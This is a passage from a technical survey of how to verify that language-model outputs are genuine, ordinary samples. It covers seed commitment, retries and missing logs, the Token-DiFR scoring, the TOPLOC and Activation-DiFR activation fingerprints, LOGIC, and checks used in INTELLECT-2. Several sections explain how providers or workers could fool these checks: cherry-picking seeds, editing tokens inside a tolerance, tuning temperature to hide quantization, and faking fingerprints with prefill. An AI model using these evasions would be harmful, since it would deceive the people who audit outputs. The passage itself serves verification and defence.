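The author could still register 1,000 wordings of a prompt, wait for the beacon and publish the best result. *Seal, Then Sample* warns that registering many candidates in advance still lets an author benefit from a search. The log shows 1,000 entries, but if it contains only hashes, a reader can't tell that they are versions of the same prompt. Each entry should therefore name the experiment it belongs to, and the author should reveal all the entries for that experiment. An author who registers the versions as separate experiments can still hide the connection, unless readers insist on seeing those entries too.

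### Crashes and retries

In the six-step protocol, the provider knows the seed as soon as r arrives. It can generate the answer, reject it and claim that the server crashed. If the customer then sends a new r, the provider can sample a second answer.

Blum anticipated that Alice might dislike the result of the coin flip and claim that Bob's message never arrived. He proposed having both sides sign their messages, so that a judge could force them to finish. Cryptographers have since proved that no protocol between two parties alone can completely remove the advantage of quitting early.

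Most crashes of a language model don't require a new random draw. *Seal, Then Sample* recommends tying every retry to the original request. If the retry uses the same seed and the computation is bit-exact, it gives the same answer, so the provider gains nothing by claiming a crash. With ordinary kernels, a retry at a different batch size can still give different text, so the log should record every attempt.

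If a retry needs a new seed, limiting retries also limits the search over seeds. Rinberg and colleagues require that others be able to check the limit. With at most three attempts, the provider can make any answer no more than three times as likely, and the KL divergence is at most 0.62 bits.

A provider might also refuse to finish the request. Without a deadline, it could leave an unwelcome request open forever and claim that the service was slow. *Seal, Then Sample* suggests recording missed deadlines and leaves the choice of penalty to whoever runs the service.

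### Outputs missing from the log

Suppose a provider runs 1,000 requests and publishes 990 answers. If the log has 1,000 numbered entries, a reader can see that ten answers are missing, but not what they contained. Dropping a share f of the runs can shift the remaining outputs by at most log₂(1/(1 − f)) bits, which is 0.0145 bits for 1%. To reach the 8.6 bits of a best-of-1,024 search, the provider would have to drop 99.7% of its runs.

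This limit applies to the runs the claim is about, so the reader has to count the missing runs for that particular prompt or experiment, not for the whole service. A service with a million requests and a 1% failure rate has 10,000 failures, which is enough to hide a thorough search on one important prompt.

The provider might also never open a log entry for an unwelcome request. If it has to sign an acknowledgement with the request's number before it learns r, the customer can later prove that an entry is missing. This doesn't work when the provider is its own customer, since nobody else has a copy of the acknowledgement. Unlogged runs still can't produce an answer with a valid entry, but the provider can use them to find prompts on which the model tends to do well. Each published answer would then be an ordinary sample from a prompt chosen to make the model look good.

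### Programs that draw several samples

Many systems draw several answers and keep one. Beirami and colleagues describe best-of-n sampling as a popular way to improve a model's answers, so this is often legitimate. But if a program draws eight answers and shows the customer the best, that answer may not be an ordinary sample, even if it replays perfectly from a seed that nobody chose. By the best-of-n formula, this selection can shift the distribution of answers by up to 1.7 bits.

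If the program belongs to the provider, the specification should cover it too. The provider should record in the log entry how many answers the program draws and how it picks one. If it draws eight, the provider can compute a separate seed for each by hashing the main seed with a number from 1 to 8. A verifier then regenerates all eight answers and repeats the selection, which takes about eight times as much computation as checking one answer. If everything matches, the published answer is an ordinary output of the whole program, though not of the model alone.

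If the customer or another company runs the program, the provider sees only eight separate requests. Each has a valid entry, and the provider's records don't show that someone kept only one answer. Yeoh and colleagues face the same problem with a client who runs several copies of their protocol at once and keeps the best result. Their verifier takes the first result published after a time it set beforehand, though picking an available result at random would also work. A reader of AI outputs could likewise accept only the first logged answer to a registered prompt. The person who published the answer could have made the other requests from different accounts, and a log can't show that the accounts belong to one person. The first-answer rule still works if the log covers every account and the prompt was registered publicly before the first request.

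## Checking tokens against the seed when the numbers differ slightly

A seed that nobody could choose is useful only if the verifier can check the answer against it. If the provider uses ordinary kernels or a different type of GPU, the verifier's logits will differ slightly from the provider's. An honest answer will then contain a few tokens that the verifier's sampler would not have picked, so the verifier has to measure how close each token came to being picked.

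Harmless errors usually produce near misses. *MarginGate* (2026) reports that when batching changes a token, the replacement is usually one of the most likely candidates. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) tracked the probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens over 50 runs. About 90% varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, partly because most of the ten tokens had almost no probability, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5 points. If a token's probability rises from 47.5% to 52.5%, its logit has risen by only 0.2 relative to the alternatives.

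### Scoring each token

Karvonen and colleagues call their method Token-DiFR, short for Token-Divergence-From-Reference. The verifier adds the seeded noise to the prefill logits, as in any replay, but also measures how far each reported token falls short of the winner. If w is the token with the largest sum and c is the token the provider reported, the score is

δ = (ℓ_w + T·g_w) − (ℓ_c + T·g_c),

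where ℓ is a token's logit, g its Gumbel noise and T the temperature. A score of 0 means that the verifier would have picked the same token.

In the earlier three-token example, with sums of 2.30, 2.31 and −0.50, the first token scores 0.01, the second 0 and the third 2.81. The formula multiplies the noise by the temperature instead of dividing the logits by it, so scores stay in logit units and a verifier can compare them across temperatures.

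A reported token can also fall outside the verifier's top-k or top-p set, which makes its score infinite. This happens to honest providers when a token is at the edge of the set and its inclusion depends on rounding. A single infinite score would make the average infinite, so Token-DiFR caps every score at Δmax.

The verifier averages the capped scores over a batch of tokens and flags the batch if the average exceeds a threshold. It sets both the cap and the threshold using honest runs, which it generates on trusted hardware, with as many acceptable set-ups as it likes, and scores in the same way. Karvonen and colleagues usually got the best results for detecting quantization (storing numbers in fewer bits) with a cap at the 99.9th percentile of honest scores. For rare bugs, the 99.999th percentile worked better. In their experiments, a well-chosen cap could reduce the number of tokens needed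 more than fivefold.

Collecting honest runs from many set-ups is a lot of work. Karvonen and colleagues suggest instead making a small deliberate change to one reference system, such as raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, and treating anything that scores worse than the changed system as a fault. The verifier then has to accept that a provider could make the same change unnoticed.

The same approach works for other samplers. With inverse transform sampling, the score depends on how far the random number u lies from the reported token's interval. For a sampler too complicated to analyse, the verifier can add small random errors to the logits 1,000 times and count how often the sampler picks the reported token.

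### What the score detected

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 2,000 prompts in each of nine configurations, with up to 512 tokens per answer, or at most about a million tokens per configuration. The reference configuration used vLLM in BF16 on an H200 GPU, with temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 and top-k 50. Four other honest configurations changed only the GPU type, the number of GPUs or the inference software. The remaining four each had one fault: 4-bit weights, an FP8 cache for keys and values, temperature 1.1, or the wrong seed.

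In the honest configurations, about 99% of tokens matched for the two smaller models. Qwen3-30B-A3B fell below the headline figure of over 98% in some configurations. Its match rate was 99.9% when the provider and verifier had the same set-up, 97 to 98% on other hardware with vLLM, and 95% with HuggingFace's software.

Even with the wrong seed, 76 to 85% of tokens matched, because a model usually gives nearly all the probability to one token. A match rate of 90% would therefore be a poor result. With 4-bit weights, the rate was 92 to 93%.

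Karvonen and colleagues summarise detection with AUC, the probability that a batch from a faulty configuration scores higher than an honest batch. Perfect detection gives an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. For 4-bit weights on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the AUC passed 0.999 at 300 tokens. The stricter version below covers the same model, the hardest of the three models, and counts only thresholds that wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest batches.

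| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | FP8 cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

On the two smaller models, the method reliably detected 4-bit weights and wrong seeds within 100 to 500 tokens and an FP8 cache within roughly 1,000 to 5,000. The wrong-seed result matters most for selection. A verifier can detect a misreported seed within about 100 tokens, so it can check a single answer of ordinary length. The thousands of tokens needed to detect an FP8 cache usually have to come from many answers, and the result then applies to the whole batch.

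### Faults that the average missed

The average score never detected the temperature shift on Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest runs came from mixed hardware, because hardware differences hid the small scores that the shift produced. Suppose the provider's sampler, at temperature 1.1, picks token A where the verifier would pick B. The provider's sum for A was at least as large as its sum for B, so the verifier's score is at most 0.1 × (g_A − g_B). Even if the noise values g_A and g_B differ by 5, the score is no more than 0.5. In the published scores, 99.99% of the tokens that passed the verifier's filters scored 0.51 or less, while 1% of honest tokens from a single A100 scored 0.61 or more.

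On mixed hardware, the average also missed a simulated bug in which the sampler ignored the logits for 1% of tokens and picked one of the top two at random. Karvonen and colleagues then set every score below the honest 99.99th percentile to zero and averaged the rest, which gave an AUC of 1.0 at 10,000 tokens. This probably worked because the bug often picks a token that top-p should have removed. The verifier's filters excluded 0.31% of the buggy sampler's tokens, compared with at most 0.12% in the honest vLLM runs. They excluded 0.40% at temperature 1.1, so the same approach should detect the temperature shift too, though Karvonen and colleagues report it only for the bug.

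Both problems disappeared when provider and verifier used the same GPU type, number of GPUs and software. Karvonen and colleagues don't know whether the extra noise on Qwen3-30B-A3B comes from its experts or from the inference software. They left the HuggingFace runs out of the honest pool for this model, because those runs differed from the reference at least as much as an FP8 cache did. Including them made the FP8 cache hard to detect too. A verifier who counts more set-ups as honest will therefore miss more faults.

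### Tests that don't need the seed

A verifier that doesn't know the seed can still check how probable the text is under its own model. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over the tokens, where p is the probability the verifier's model gives each one. In the three-token example, the values of −ln p are 0.71, 0.81 and 2.71. Karvonen and colleagues used cross-entropy as their baseline and found that it needed about 5 to 10 times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect some faults, including quantization. It did better than the average Token-DiFR score on the temperature shift, because a higher temperature directly makes unlikely tokens more common.

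The two measures give these averages for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Configuration | Matching tokens | Average Token-DiFR score | Average cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 99% | 0.00 | 0.50 to 0.51 |
| FP8 cache | 97% | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| 4-bit weights, temperature 0.89 | 93% | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 0.51 | 0.51 |

A dishonest provider can easily manipulate cross-entropy. Quantization errors make the text less plausible to the genuine model, and a lower temperature makes it more plausible. The provider can therefore serve a cheap 4-bit model and lower the temperature until the two effects cancel. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, detection by cross-entropy fell to nearly chance.

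In the table, a temperature of 0.89 lowers the average too far, to 0.46. Any average below the honest one passed in the experiment, so a verifier who also flagged unusually low values could have caught this provider. But some temperature between 0.89 and 1 would give exactly the honest average.

Lowering the temperature doesn't help a provider hide a quantized model from Token-DiFR, because the verifier compares each token with the specific one that the seed selects. The quantized model already picks the wrong token in some places, and the wrong temperature makes it pick the wrong token in others. Lowering the temperature raised the average score from 0.04 to 0.05.

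Cross-entropy is also of little use against a search over seeds, as the wrong-seed row shows. Texts generated with the wrong seed are still ordinary samples from the right model, so their average cross-entropy is the same as for honest runs.

Other seedless tests compare whole distributions. Karvonen and colleagues describe one that draws 100 reference answers per prompt and still can't reliably tell an 8-bit model from the original. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) sent 12 prompts that the model answers with a single digit to seven services offering DeepSeek V4 Flash, 50 times per prompt for each service, and compared the digit frequencies with the official service's probabilities. Such a comparison can show that a service is running the wrong model, but not that a particular answer was an ordinary draw.

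### Auditing services at temperature zero

At temperature zero, where no seed is needed, the score is the gap between the highest logit and the reported token's logit. The provider doesn't have to cooperate with the test or know about it.

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues audited five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's score fell between those of the researchers' own BF16 and FP8-cache runs, consistent with the near-BF16 precision it advertised. SiliconFlow scored close to an FP8 model, which it said it was serving. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence. The audit therefore found that these two services used a different specification, which doesn't necessarily mean they served a worse model.

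The package *token-difr* lets users run such an audit without a GPU. It collects answers from one service and sends them to another, by default Fireworks, which returns the probability of every token in them. An audit with 100 prompts and 20,000 tokens usually costs less than two cents. The user has to trust Fireworks, or first check it against the model developer's own service.

According to the package's documentation, match rates are generally above 95%. A different model lowers the rate by 20 points or more, and a different system prompt lowers it by 5 to 20. FP8 quantization and converting the answer's text back into tokens, which doesn't always recover the original ones, each lower it by 1 to 3 points, so either could explain a match rate of 96%. When services return the tokens themselves, match rates often exceed 98%.

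These audits test the weights and the prompt but not the random draws, and a provider could treat temperature-zero requests differently from the rest. *token-difr* is limited to temperature zero because services have no common way of turning a seed into noise. Karvonen and colleagues point out in the conference version of their paper that if services adopted one and kept the seeds, a verifier could later check any logged request.

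### Speculative decoding

Many services speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. Karvonen and colleagues did not test Token-DiFR with speculative decoding, because their version of vLLM did not support it.

In the standard method, the server keeps a proposed token with probability min(1, q/p), where p is the draft model's probability for the token and q is the main model's. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(q − p, 0). The answers have the same distribution as the main model's, but the same seed produces different text with a different draft model. To replay an answer, the verifier needs both models and a record of which tokens were accepted proposals, which were replacements, and which were the extra tokens that the main model adds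 after accepting every proposal.

*Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2024) avoids this by giving the draft model and the main model the same Gumbel noise. The main model picks its token exactly as it would have alone, and the server keeps the draft model's proposal only if it matches. A poor draft model slows the server down but can't change the text, so the specification doesn't need to mention the draft model.

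However, the two models may agree less often with shared noise than with the standard method. If D is the total variation distance between their distributions (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), the standard method accepts a proposal with probability 1 − D, while shared noise guarantees a probability of at least (1 − D)/(1 + D). In practice, the loss is often small. Suppose one model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the other gives each 1/3. Then D is 1/3 and the guarantee is 1/2, but Daliri and colleagues calculate that shared noise achieves 2/3, the same as the standard method.

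Newer systems have similar rules. *ReAnchor* (2026) keeps a proposal only if it matches a token drawn from the main model. *On the SPOT* (2026) proves that, with shared Gumbel noise, the draft model also can't affect the output of diffusion language models, which don't have to write from left to right. If the noise comes from a known seed, Token-DiFR should work without changes on an ordinary model served this way.

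The verifier would still need a tolerance, because checking several tokens in one pass changes the rounding. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) compared ordinary greedy decoding with a version that checked four tokens at a time. The text changed for 60 of 77 multiple-choice questions from the ARC benchmark. For 52 of those 60, both texts named an answer option, and the options always matched.

### How much choice a tolerance leaves the provider

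If the verifier accepts small errors, a dishonest provider can make such errors on purpose. Wherever two tokens are nearly tied, it can report the one it prefers and blame rounding. The derivation below bounds this freedom. It extends the earlier Gumbel-max proof and is not a result from Karvonen and colleagues' paper.

Suppose the verifier rejects an answer if any token scores more than t. Token i passes if

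ℓᵢ + t + T·gᵢ ≥ ℓⱼ + T·gⱼ for every other token j.

This is the condition for token i to win if its logit were higher by t. By the Gumbel-max proof, a token of probability p therefore passes with probability

p·e^(t/T) / (1 + p·(e^(t/T) − 1)),

which is at most p·e^(t/T). With t = 0.1 and T = 1, each token becomes at most 10.5% more likely to be acceptable than it was to be sampled. In the three-token example, the probabilities rise from 0.490, 0.444 and 0.066 to 0.515, 0.468 and 0.073. They now add up to 1.056, because at about one position in 18 the provider can choose between two tokens.

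If the noise at each position is independent, the chance that all n tokens of a given text pass is the product of their separate chances. This is at most e^(nt/T) times the probability that the model writes the text. A provider can get the text accepted only when all its tokens pass. So if the provider didn't choose the seed and the prompt was fixed beforehand, the chance of getting the text accepted is at most e^(nt/T) times the model's probability of writing it, even if the provider knows all the noise in advance and has unlimited computing power. Adding up over texts gives the same limit for any set of answers, such as all those that recommend a certain product.

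For t = 0.1, T = 1 and n = 500, the limit is e^50, which is 50 nats or about 72 bits. A search over 1,024 seeds gives the provider at most 10 bits of freedom, so in the worst case even this small tolerance gives far more. The limit also does not restrict any kind of answer that the model gives more often than once in 5 × 10²¹ tries.

Real text leaves much less room for alternatives, because a token that is already nearly certain can hardly become more likely. The wrong-seed experiment allows a rough estimate. Two independent draws match with probability Σp², the sum of the squared token probabilities, and for Llama 3.1 8B they matched 76% of the time. When t is small, the average number of acceptable tokens at a position is about 1 + (t/T)(1 − Σp²), or 1.024 for Llama with t = 0.1. Over 500 tokens, that gives about 140,000 acceptable texts (1.024⁵⁰⁰). For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which matched 85%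 of the time, the estimate is about 1,700.

A provider who can choose among 140,000 acceptable texts has roughly as much freedom (about 17 bits) as one who can try 140,000 seeds. Generating all of the texts would cost at most $210 at three dollars per million tokens. A seed protocol that prevents even one retry is therefore of limited use if the verifier accepts gaps of 0.1 at every token.

The size of the tolerance t makes a large difference. With t = 0.0025, the worst case for 500 tokens is only 1.25 nats, or 1.8 bits, and Llama would have about 1.35 acceptable texts on average.

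*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) calculates a similar limit, called a manipulation band, for a system that proves individual API answers correct. Song wants providers to publish the band for each model and temperature. At temperature 1, its estimated width is 0.08 to 0.24 if the server computes logits in BF16 and about 0.0025 in FP32, so Song requires FP32 logits. The band widens as the temperature falls. Song doesn't try to prevent manipulation inside the band, because such manipulation saves the provider no computation. That is reasonable if the only concern is cost-cutting, but a provider that wants to choose its answers could still use the band to do so.

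The FP32 figure doesn't apply directly to Token-DiFR. Song's system recomputes only the last step, from the hidden state that the provider recorded to the logits. A verifier who recomputes the whole model in BF16 also picks up rounding errors from all the earlier layers.

### Why the sampler matters

The limit depends on every token having its own noise. With the inverse transform, a small error in the probabilities shifts the boundaries between tokens, so the verifier might accept any token whose interval comes within 0.01 of u. A token with a probability of one in a million would then be acceptable about 2% of the time, 20,000 times as often as the model would pick it. With Gumbel noise and t = 0.1, the same token is acceptable 1.1 times in a million.

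Song rejects the inverse transform over the whole vocabulary for this reason. To save computation, the system divides the vocabulary into groups of 32 tokens, picks a group with Gumbel noise, and uses the inverse transform only inside that group.

Honest replays also match the original tokens less often when sampling uses the inverse transform. Song simulated samplers whose logits differed by random noise with a scale of 0.1. The samplers picked the same token 95% of the time when each token had its own Gumbel noise, but only 55% of the time with the inverse transform, which uses a single random number for the whole vocabulary.

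### A limit on each token or on the average

Token-DiFR's capped average doesn't limit the provider's choices in this way. Suppose the cap is 0.2 and the verifier accepts an average of up to 0.002. Over 500 tokens, the scores can add up to 1, so the provider can replace five tokens with any others. A token that the model would write once in a trillion tries adds the same 0.2 as a mildly unusual one. If the provider inserted a "not" and then followed the seed honestly, every later token would score 0, because the verifier scores each one in the context of the altered text. In a batch of 5,000 tokens, the provider could replace 50, all of them in one answer.

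Without the cap, a one-in-a-trillion token would typically score about 28, because its logit lies roughly that far below the leading ones. The cap exists because honest runs also produce extreme scores. When Qwen3-8B ran on the reference set-up, the verifier's filters excluded 0.05% of its tokens, and 0.1% of the rest scored above 0.21. If these cases are independent, a rule that rejects any answer with a token above 0.21 would reject 53% of honest 500-token answers. Raising the limit to 1.89 would still reject 26% of them, and the worst case would grow to 945 nats, which is too high to be a useful limit in practice.

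Most of the extreme scores probably come from top-p. Rounding can put a borderline token inside the provider's top-p set but outside the verifier's, which makes its score infinite. It can also do the reverse, in which case a token the provider excluded may win by a wide margin in the verifier's calculation. Song's system works out which tokens could be in the set, given the permitted error in the logits, and accepts any of them that also pass the noise check. A verifier could do the same with Token-DiFR, or the specification could leave out top-p and top-k.

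With ordinary BF16 kernels, the average score is good evidence that the provider ran the right model with the right seed, but weak evidence that it didn't change a few words. A strict limit on every token requires the two sets of logits to agree much more closely. EigenAI's kernels achieved this, with logits that differed by only about 0.0000001 between an A100 and an H100. A limit of 0.000001 per token would leave ample room for that difference, and over 500 tokens at temperature 1 it would allow the provider at most 0.0005 nats in total.

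## Checking a compressed record of the model's activations

When a degraded model picks the same token as the genuine one, checking that token provides almost no evidence of the substitution, which is why Token-DiFR needed up to 10,000 tokens to detect an FP8 cache. The two models' internal values, or activations, differ at every token, even when both pick the same one. A provider can save a short record of these activations, called an activation fingerprint, while it generates an answer. The verifier then recomputes the activations and compares them with the fingerprint.

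An ordinary hash of the final hidden state works only in a bit-exact system, because changing a single bit of the state completely changes the hash. A locality-sensitive hash gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so the verifier can measure the distance between two hashes and ignore small differences.

### How TOPLOC builds its record

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, describe a hash of this kind for language models. They developed it at Prime Intellect, a company that trains models on computers contributed by strangers. It works as follows:

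1. The provider collects the last-layer hidden states of 32 tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, each state has 4,096 entries, so there are 131,072 numbers, which take up 262 kilobytes.
2. It picks the 128 numbers with the largest absolute values and notes their positions.
3. It finds a polynomial that gives the right value at each of the 128 positions, and stores the polynomial's coefficients.
4. The verifier runs the prompt and answer through the model with prefill and finds its own 128 largest numbers.
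5. It evaluates the provider's polynomial at the positions of these numbers and compares the results with its own values.

The polynomial saves space because the provider doesn't have to store the positions. Suppose the record covers only two numbers, a 7 at position 5 and a 3 at position 9, and all arithmetic is modulo 11, which keeps only the remainder after division by 11. The slope of the line through the two points is (3 − 7)/(9 − 5) = −1, which is 10 modulo 11, and the line is 1 + 10x. At position 5 the line gives 51, which leaves a remainder of 7, and at position 9 it gives 91, which leaves a remainder of 3. The provider stores the coefficients 1 and 10 instead of two values and two positions.

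A verifier whose largest numbers are also at positions 5 and 9 recovers both values. If its second number is at position 8 instead, the line gives 81, which leaves a remainder of 4, a number unrelated to any value in the provider's hidden state.

The real polynomial has 128 coefficients of two bytes each. Two more bytes hold a divisor that shortens the positions to 16 bits. Each record therefore takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the size of the full states. A 500-token answer needs 16 records, or about 4 kilobytes.

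To compare two values, the verifier splits each into an exponent, which gives the power of two just below it, and a mantissa, which gives its place between that power and the next. BF16 divides this range into 128 steps. For example, 20.5 lies between 16 and 32 and has a mantissa of 36. The next BF16 number, 20.625, has the same exponent and a mantissa of 37. TOPLOC accepts a record if it passes three tests:

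- At most 38 of the 128 exponents differ.
- Among the values whose exponents match, the mean difference between mantissas is at most 10.
- The median difference is at most 8.

Rounding error changes large values proportionally less than small ones. Each entry of a hidden state is a sum of contributions from all the layers, and the rounding error in that sum is of similar size whether the total is large or small. An error of 0.05 changes an entry of 20 by a quarter of a percent, but it can reverse the sign of an entry that is 0.02 because larger contributions cancelled out.

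Some entries near the bottom of the top 128 will still drop out of the verifier's list, and others will take their place. At each new position, the polynomial returns an essentially random number, which usually has the wrong exponent. This is why TOPLOC has to allow so many mismatches.

### What TOPLOC detects

Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC with Llama 3.1 8B, INTELLECT-1 and Gemma 2 9B on prompts from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. In the honest runs, they varied the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the attention kernel between provider and verifier. In the dishonest runs, they changed the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. With the thresholds used, TOPLOC accepted every honest run and rejected every dishonest one.

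TOPLOC separates FP8 from BF16 only weakly. A mean mantissa difference of 10 corresponds to a 4 to 8% change in the values, and a model with slightly less precise arithmetic can produce smaller changes than that. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's single set of thresholds for all models fails to detect minor deviations such as quantization.

The fault is mostly in TOPLOC's thresholds, since its records contain enough information to do better. When Karvonen and colleagues instead fitted a threshold to honest runs of each model, they could identify an FP8 cache from the records with an AUC above 0.999. A verifier who uses TOPLOC to look for cost-cutting should therefore calibrate the threshold for the model being checked.

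The verifier also needs the model's weights. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) object in *TensorCommitments* that a TOPLOC verifier has to rerun the model on a large GPU. They acknowledge, however, that the commitments they propose instead don't establish where a text came from.

### Random projections

Karvonen and colleagues propose another fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, which doesn't depend on finding the largest values. Provider and verifier use a shared random number to generate the same matrix P, with k rows and D columns, where D is the length of the hidden state. The rows are perpendicular to one another and point in random directions. For a hidden state a, the provider stores only the k numbers

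f = P·a.

The verifier computes the same product from its own hidden state, â, and measures the distance between the results:

d = ‖P·a − P·â‖.

On average, the projection multiplies the squared distance between two hidden states by k/D. With k = 8 and D = 4,096, it shrinks every distance by a factor of about 23. Harmless and suspicious differences shrink by the same factor, so the verifier can still tell them apart. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that random projections approximately preserve relative distances.

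The approximation is rough for a single token. With eight rows, the squared distance is typically off by about half, and with 32 rows by about a quarter. Averaging over several tokens reduces this error.

The next table gives the AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, counting only thresholds that wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest batches, as in the earlier table for Token-DiFR.

| Tokens in the batch | 4-bit weights | FP8 cache | Wrong seed | Temperature 1.1 |
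|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.666 | 0.512 | 0.508 | 0.508 |
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.571 | 0.507 | 0.508 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.507 | 0.508 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.929 | 0.507 | 0.508 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.506 | 0.507 |

Karvonen and colleagues' main result is that two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999, but this sets no limit on false positives. When false positives are limited, detection takes four tokens, compared with about 1,000 for Token-DiFR. Sixteen tokens are enough to detect an FP8 cache, so a verifier can do so from a single short answer.

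The fingerprint can't be used to check the seed or the temperature, because neither is used to compute the hidden states from the tokens. Without the limit on false positives, the AUC for a wrong seed is about 0.85, but this probably reflects differences in hardware, because the honest runs came from several set-ups while every faulty run used a single H200.

Activation-DiFR also needs less data than TOPLOC. Karvonen and colleagues varied the amount of data in each record and looked for the smallest that could detect an FP8 cache with an AUC of 0.999:

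| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR (bytes per token) | TOPLOC (bytes per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, both on H200 | 0.312 | 0.625 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, both on H200 | 0.281 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on A100 and verifier on H200 | 7.25 | 32 |

The record can take up less than one byte per token because the provider doesn't have to record every token. Karvonen and colleagues put the overall saving at 25 to 75%, although their results for mismatched GPUs show savings of up to 86%. The type of GPU matters more than the choice of fingerprint. When the provider used an A100 instead of an H200, Activation-DiFR needed about 26 times as much data.

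This sensitivity requires the provider to change its inference software to save the fingerprints, whereas Token-DiFR needs only the tokens.

### Records of log-probabilities

*LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes a record that most inference software can already produce. For each generated token, the provider saves the log-probabilities of the most likely candidate tokens. With 20 candidates, this takes 25 to 31 bytes per token after compression, compared with about 8 for TOPLOC.

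The verifier recomputes the log-probabilities at randomly chosen positions, ten by default. It pools the values for all candidates that appear on both lists and compares the two pools with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.

Singh tested this on Llama 3.2 3B with 10,000 prompts. LOGIC accepts scores of at least 0.95. Honest providers on an H100 and an RTX 4090 scored above 0.999, while an FP8 version of the model scored about 0.150 and a 1-billion-parameter model about 0.006.

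These scores are p-values, but they don't have their usual meaning. If the two pools were independent samples from the same distribution, a p-value would exceed 0.95 only about 5% of the time, so LOGIC would reject nearly every honest provider. An honest provider passes because its pool contains the same candidates at the same positions as the verifier's, with almost identical values. The threshold therefore has to be calibrated on honest runs, like the thresholds of the other methods. The test also ignores which token had which probability, because it pools the values.

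Singh presents LOGIC as a defence against providers that process the prompt with the claimed model and then generate the answer with a cheaper one. TOPLOC also records the hidden states of generated tokens, so a provider that recorded the cheaper model's states would fail its check. Singh writes, incorrectly, that TOPLOC checks only the prompt and so can't detect this substitution. Neither method catches a provider that takes the cheaper model's finished answer and runs the claimed model over it.

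### Processing a text is different from generating it

Prefill returns genuine activations for any text, whether a person typed it, a cheaper model wrote it or the provider picked it from a million samples. A provider can therefore run the claimed model over such a text once and present the fingerprint as a by-product of generation. No threshold can fix this, because the fingerprint is genuine and shows only that someone ran the claimed weights over the text. If the provider replaced "safe" with "unsafe" before the run, the altered text would have the same kind of fingerprint as an ordinary sample. Karvonen and colleagues make this objection to TOPLOC and LOGIC, and it also applies to their own Activation-DiFR.

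They argue that fingerprints still remove the main reason to cheat, because a provider using a degraded model must also pay to run the genuine one. The provider does have to load the genuine model, so it saves no memory, but it can still save on computation because prefill is three to five times as fast as generation. Suppose a provider sells a 70-billion-parameter model, generates the answers with an 8-billion-parameter one, and then runs the large model over them. If costs are proportional to size, generation costs 11% of what it would with the large model and prefill adds another 20 to 33%, so the provider saves more than half.

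The check does even less to deter a provider that wants to pick or edit its answers. Such a provider is willing to run the genuine model, and one extra prefill per published answer takes very little compute.

The claim that an output is an ordinary sample rests on five premises. A fingerprint supports only the first, that the provider used the specified weights and settings. That support is partial because a fingerprint provides evidence about the weights and the prompt but not about the sampling settings. It also doesn't show whether the provider chose the seed or left out unfavourable runs.

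Commercial services nevertheless rely on fingerprints alone. The service engy, which runs open models on consumer GPUs, attaches a TOPLOC fingerprint to every response and describes it as "the check enforced today". It is adding audits in which someone recomputes randomly chosen matrix multiplications with the published weights. These audits make the computation harder to fake, but they don't test whether the sampler chose the tokens.

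### Looking at token probabilities and endings

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes Prime Intellect's first large test of TOPLOC, in which it trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Anyone with a suitable GPU could join as a worker and generate answers, while Prime Intellect's own machines did the training. Workers had an incentive to cheat by using a smaller model, stopping early or choosing easy problems.

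Every answer came with TOPLOC fingerprints, and producing them slowed generation by about 1%. Trusted machines checked random subsets of the uploaded files, usually within a minute. If a file failed the check, the worker lost its stake and had to leave the network.

A worker could generate text with a small model and use the large one only for prefill, so Jaghouar and colleagues added a check on token probabilities. The verifier looks up the probability that the large model assigns to each reported token. If the large model sampled the text, most of these probabilities are close to 1 and few are close to 0, because a token with a probability of 0.001 comes up only about once in 1,000 draws. A small model sometimes generates tokens to which the large one assigns a probability near 0, which creates a second peak there.

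This check catches careless substitution, but it has the same weaknesses as cross-entropy. A worker can still pass by lowering the small model's temperature, replacing the few tokens to which the large model assigns low probability, or submitting the best of 1,000 genuine samples.

Another check makes it harder for workers to cut answers short to save computation. An answer must either reach the maximum length or finish with the end-of-text token, and in the second case the model must have given that token a probability above 0.1. A worker can still cut answers short by choosing the end token every time its probability is above 0.1. At a probability of 0.11, an honest sampler would choose it only about one time in nine.

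A lower limit on the end token's probability can also reject honest answers. Fanucci and El Hassani (2026), in *Gumbel Substitution*, found that the end token in honest answers to instruction-following tasks sometimes had a probability as low as 0.00000066. A check against the sampling noise accepts these answers, because the end token had the highest score after the noise was added.

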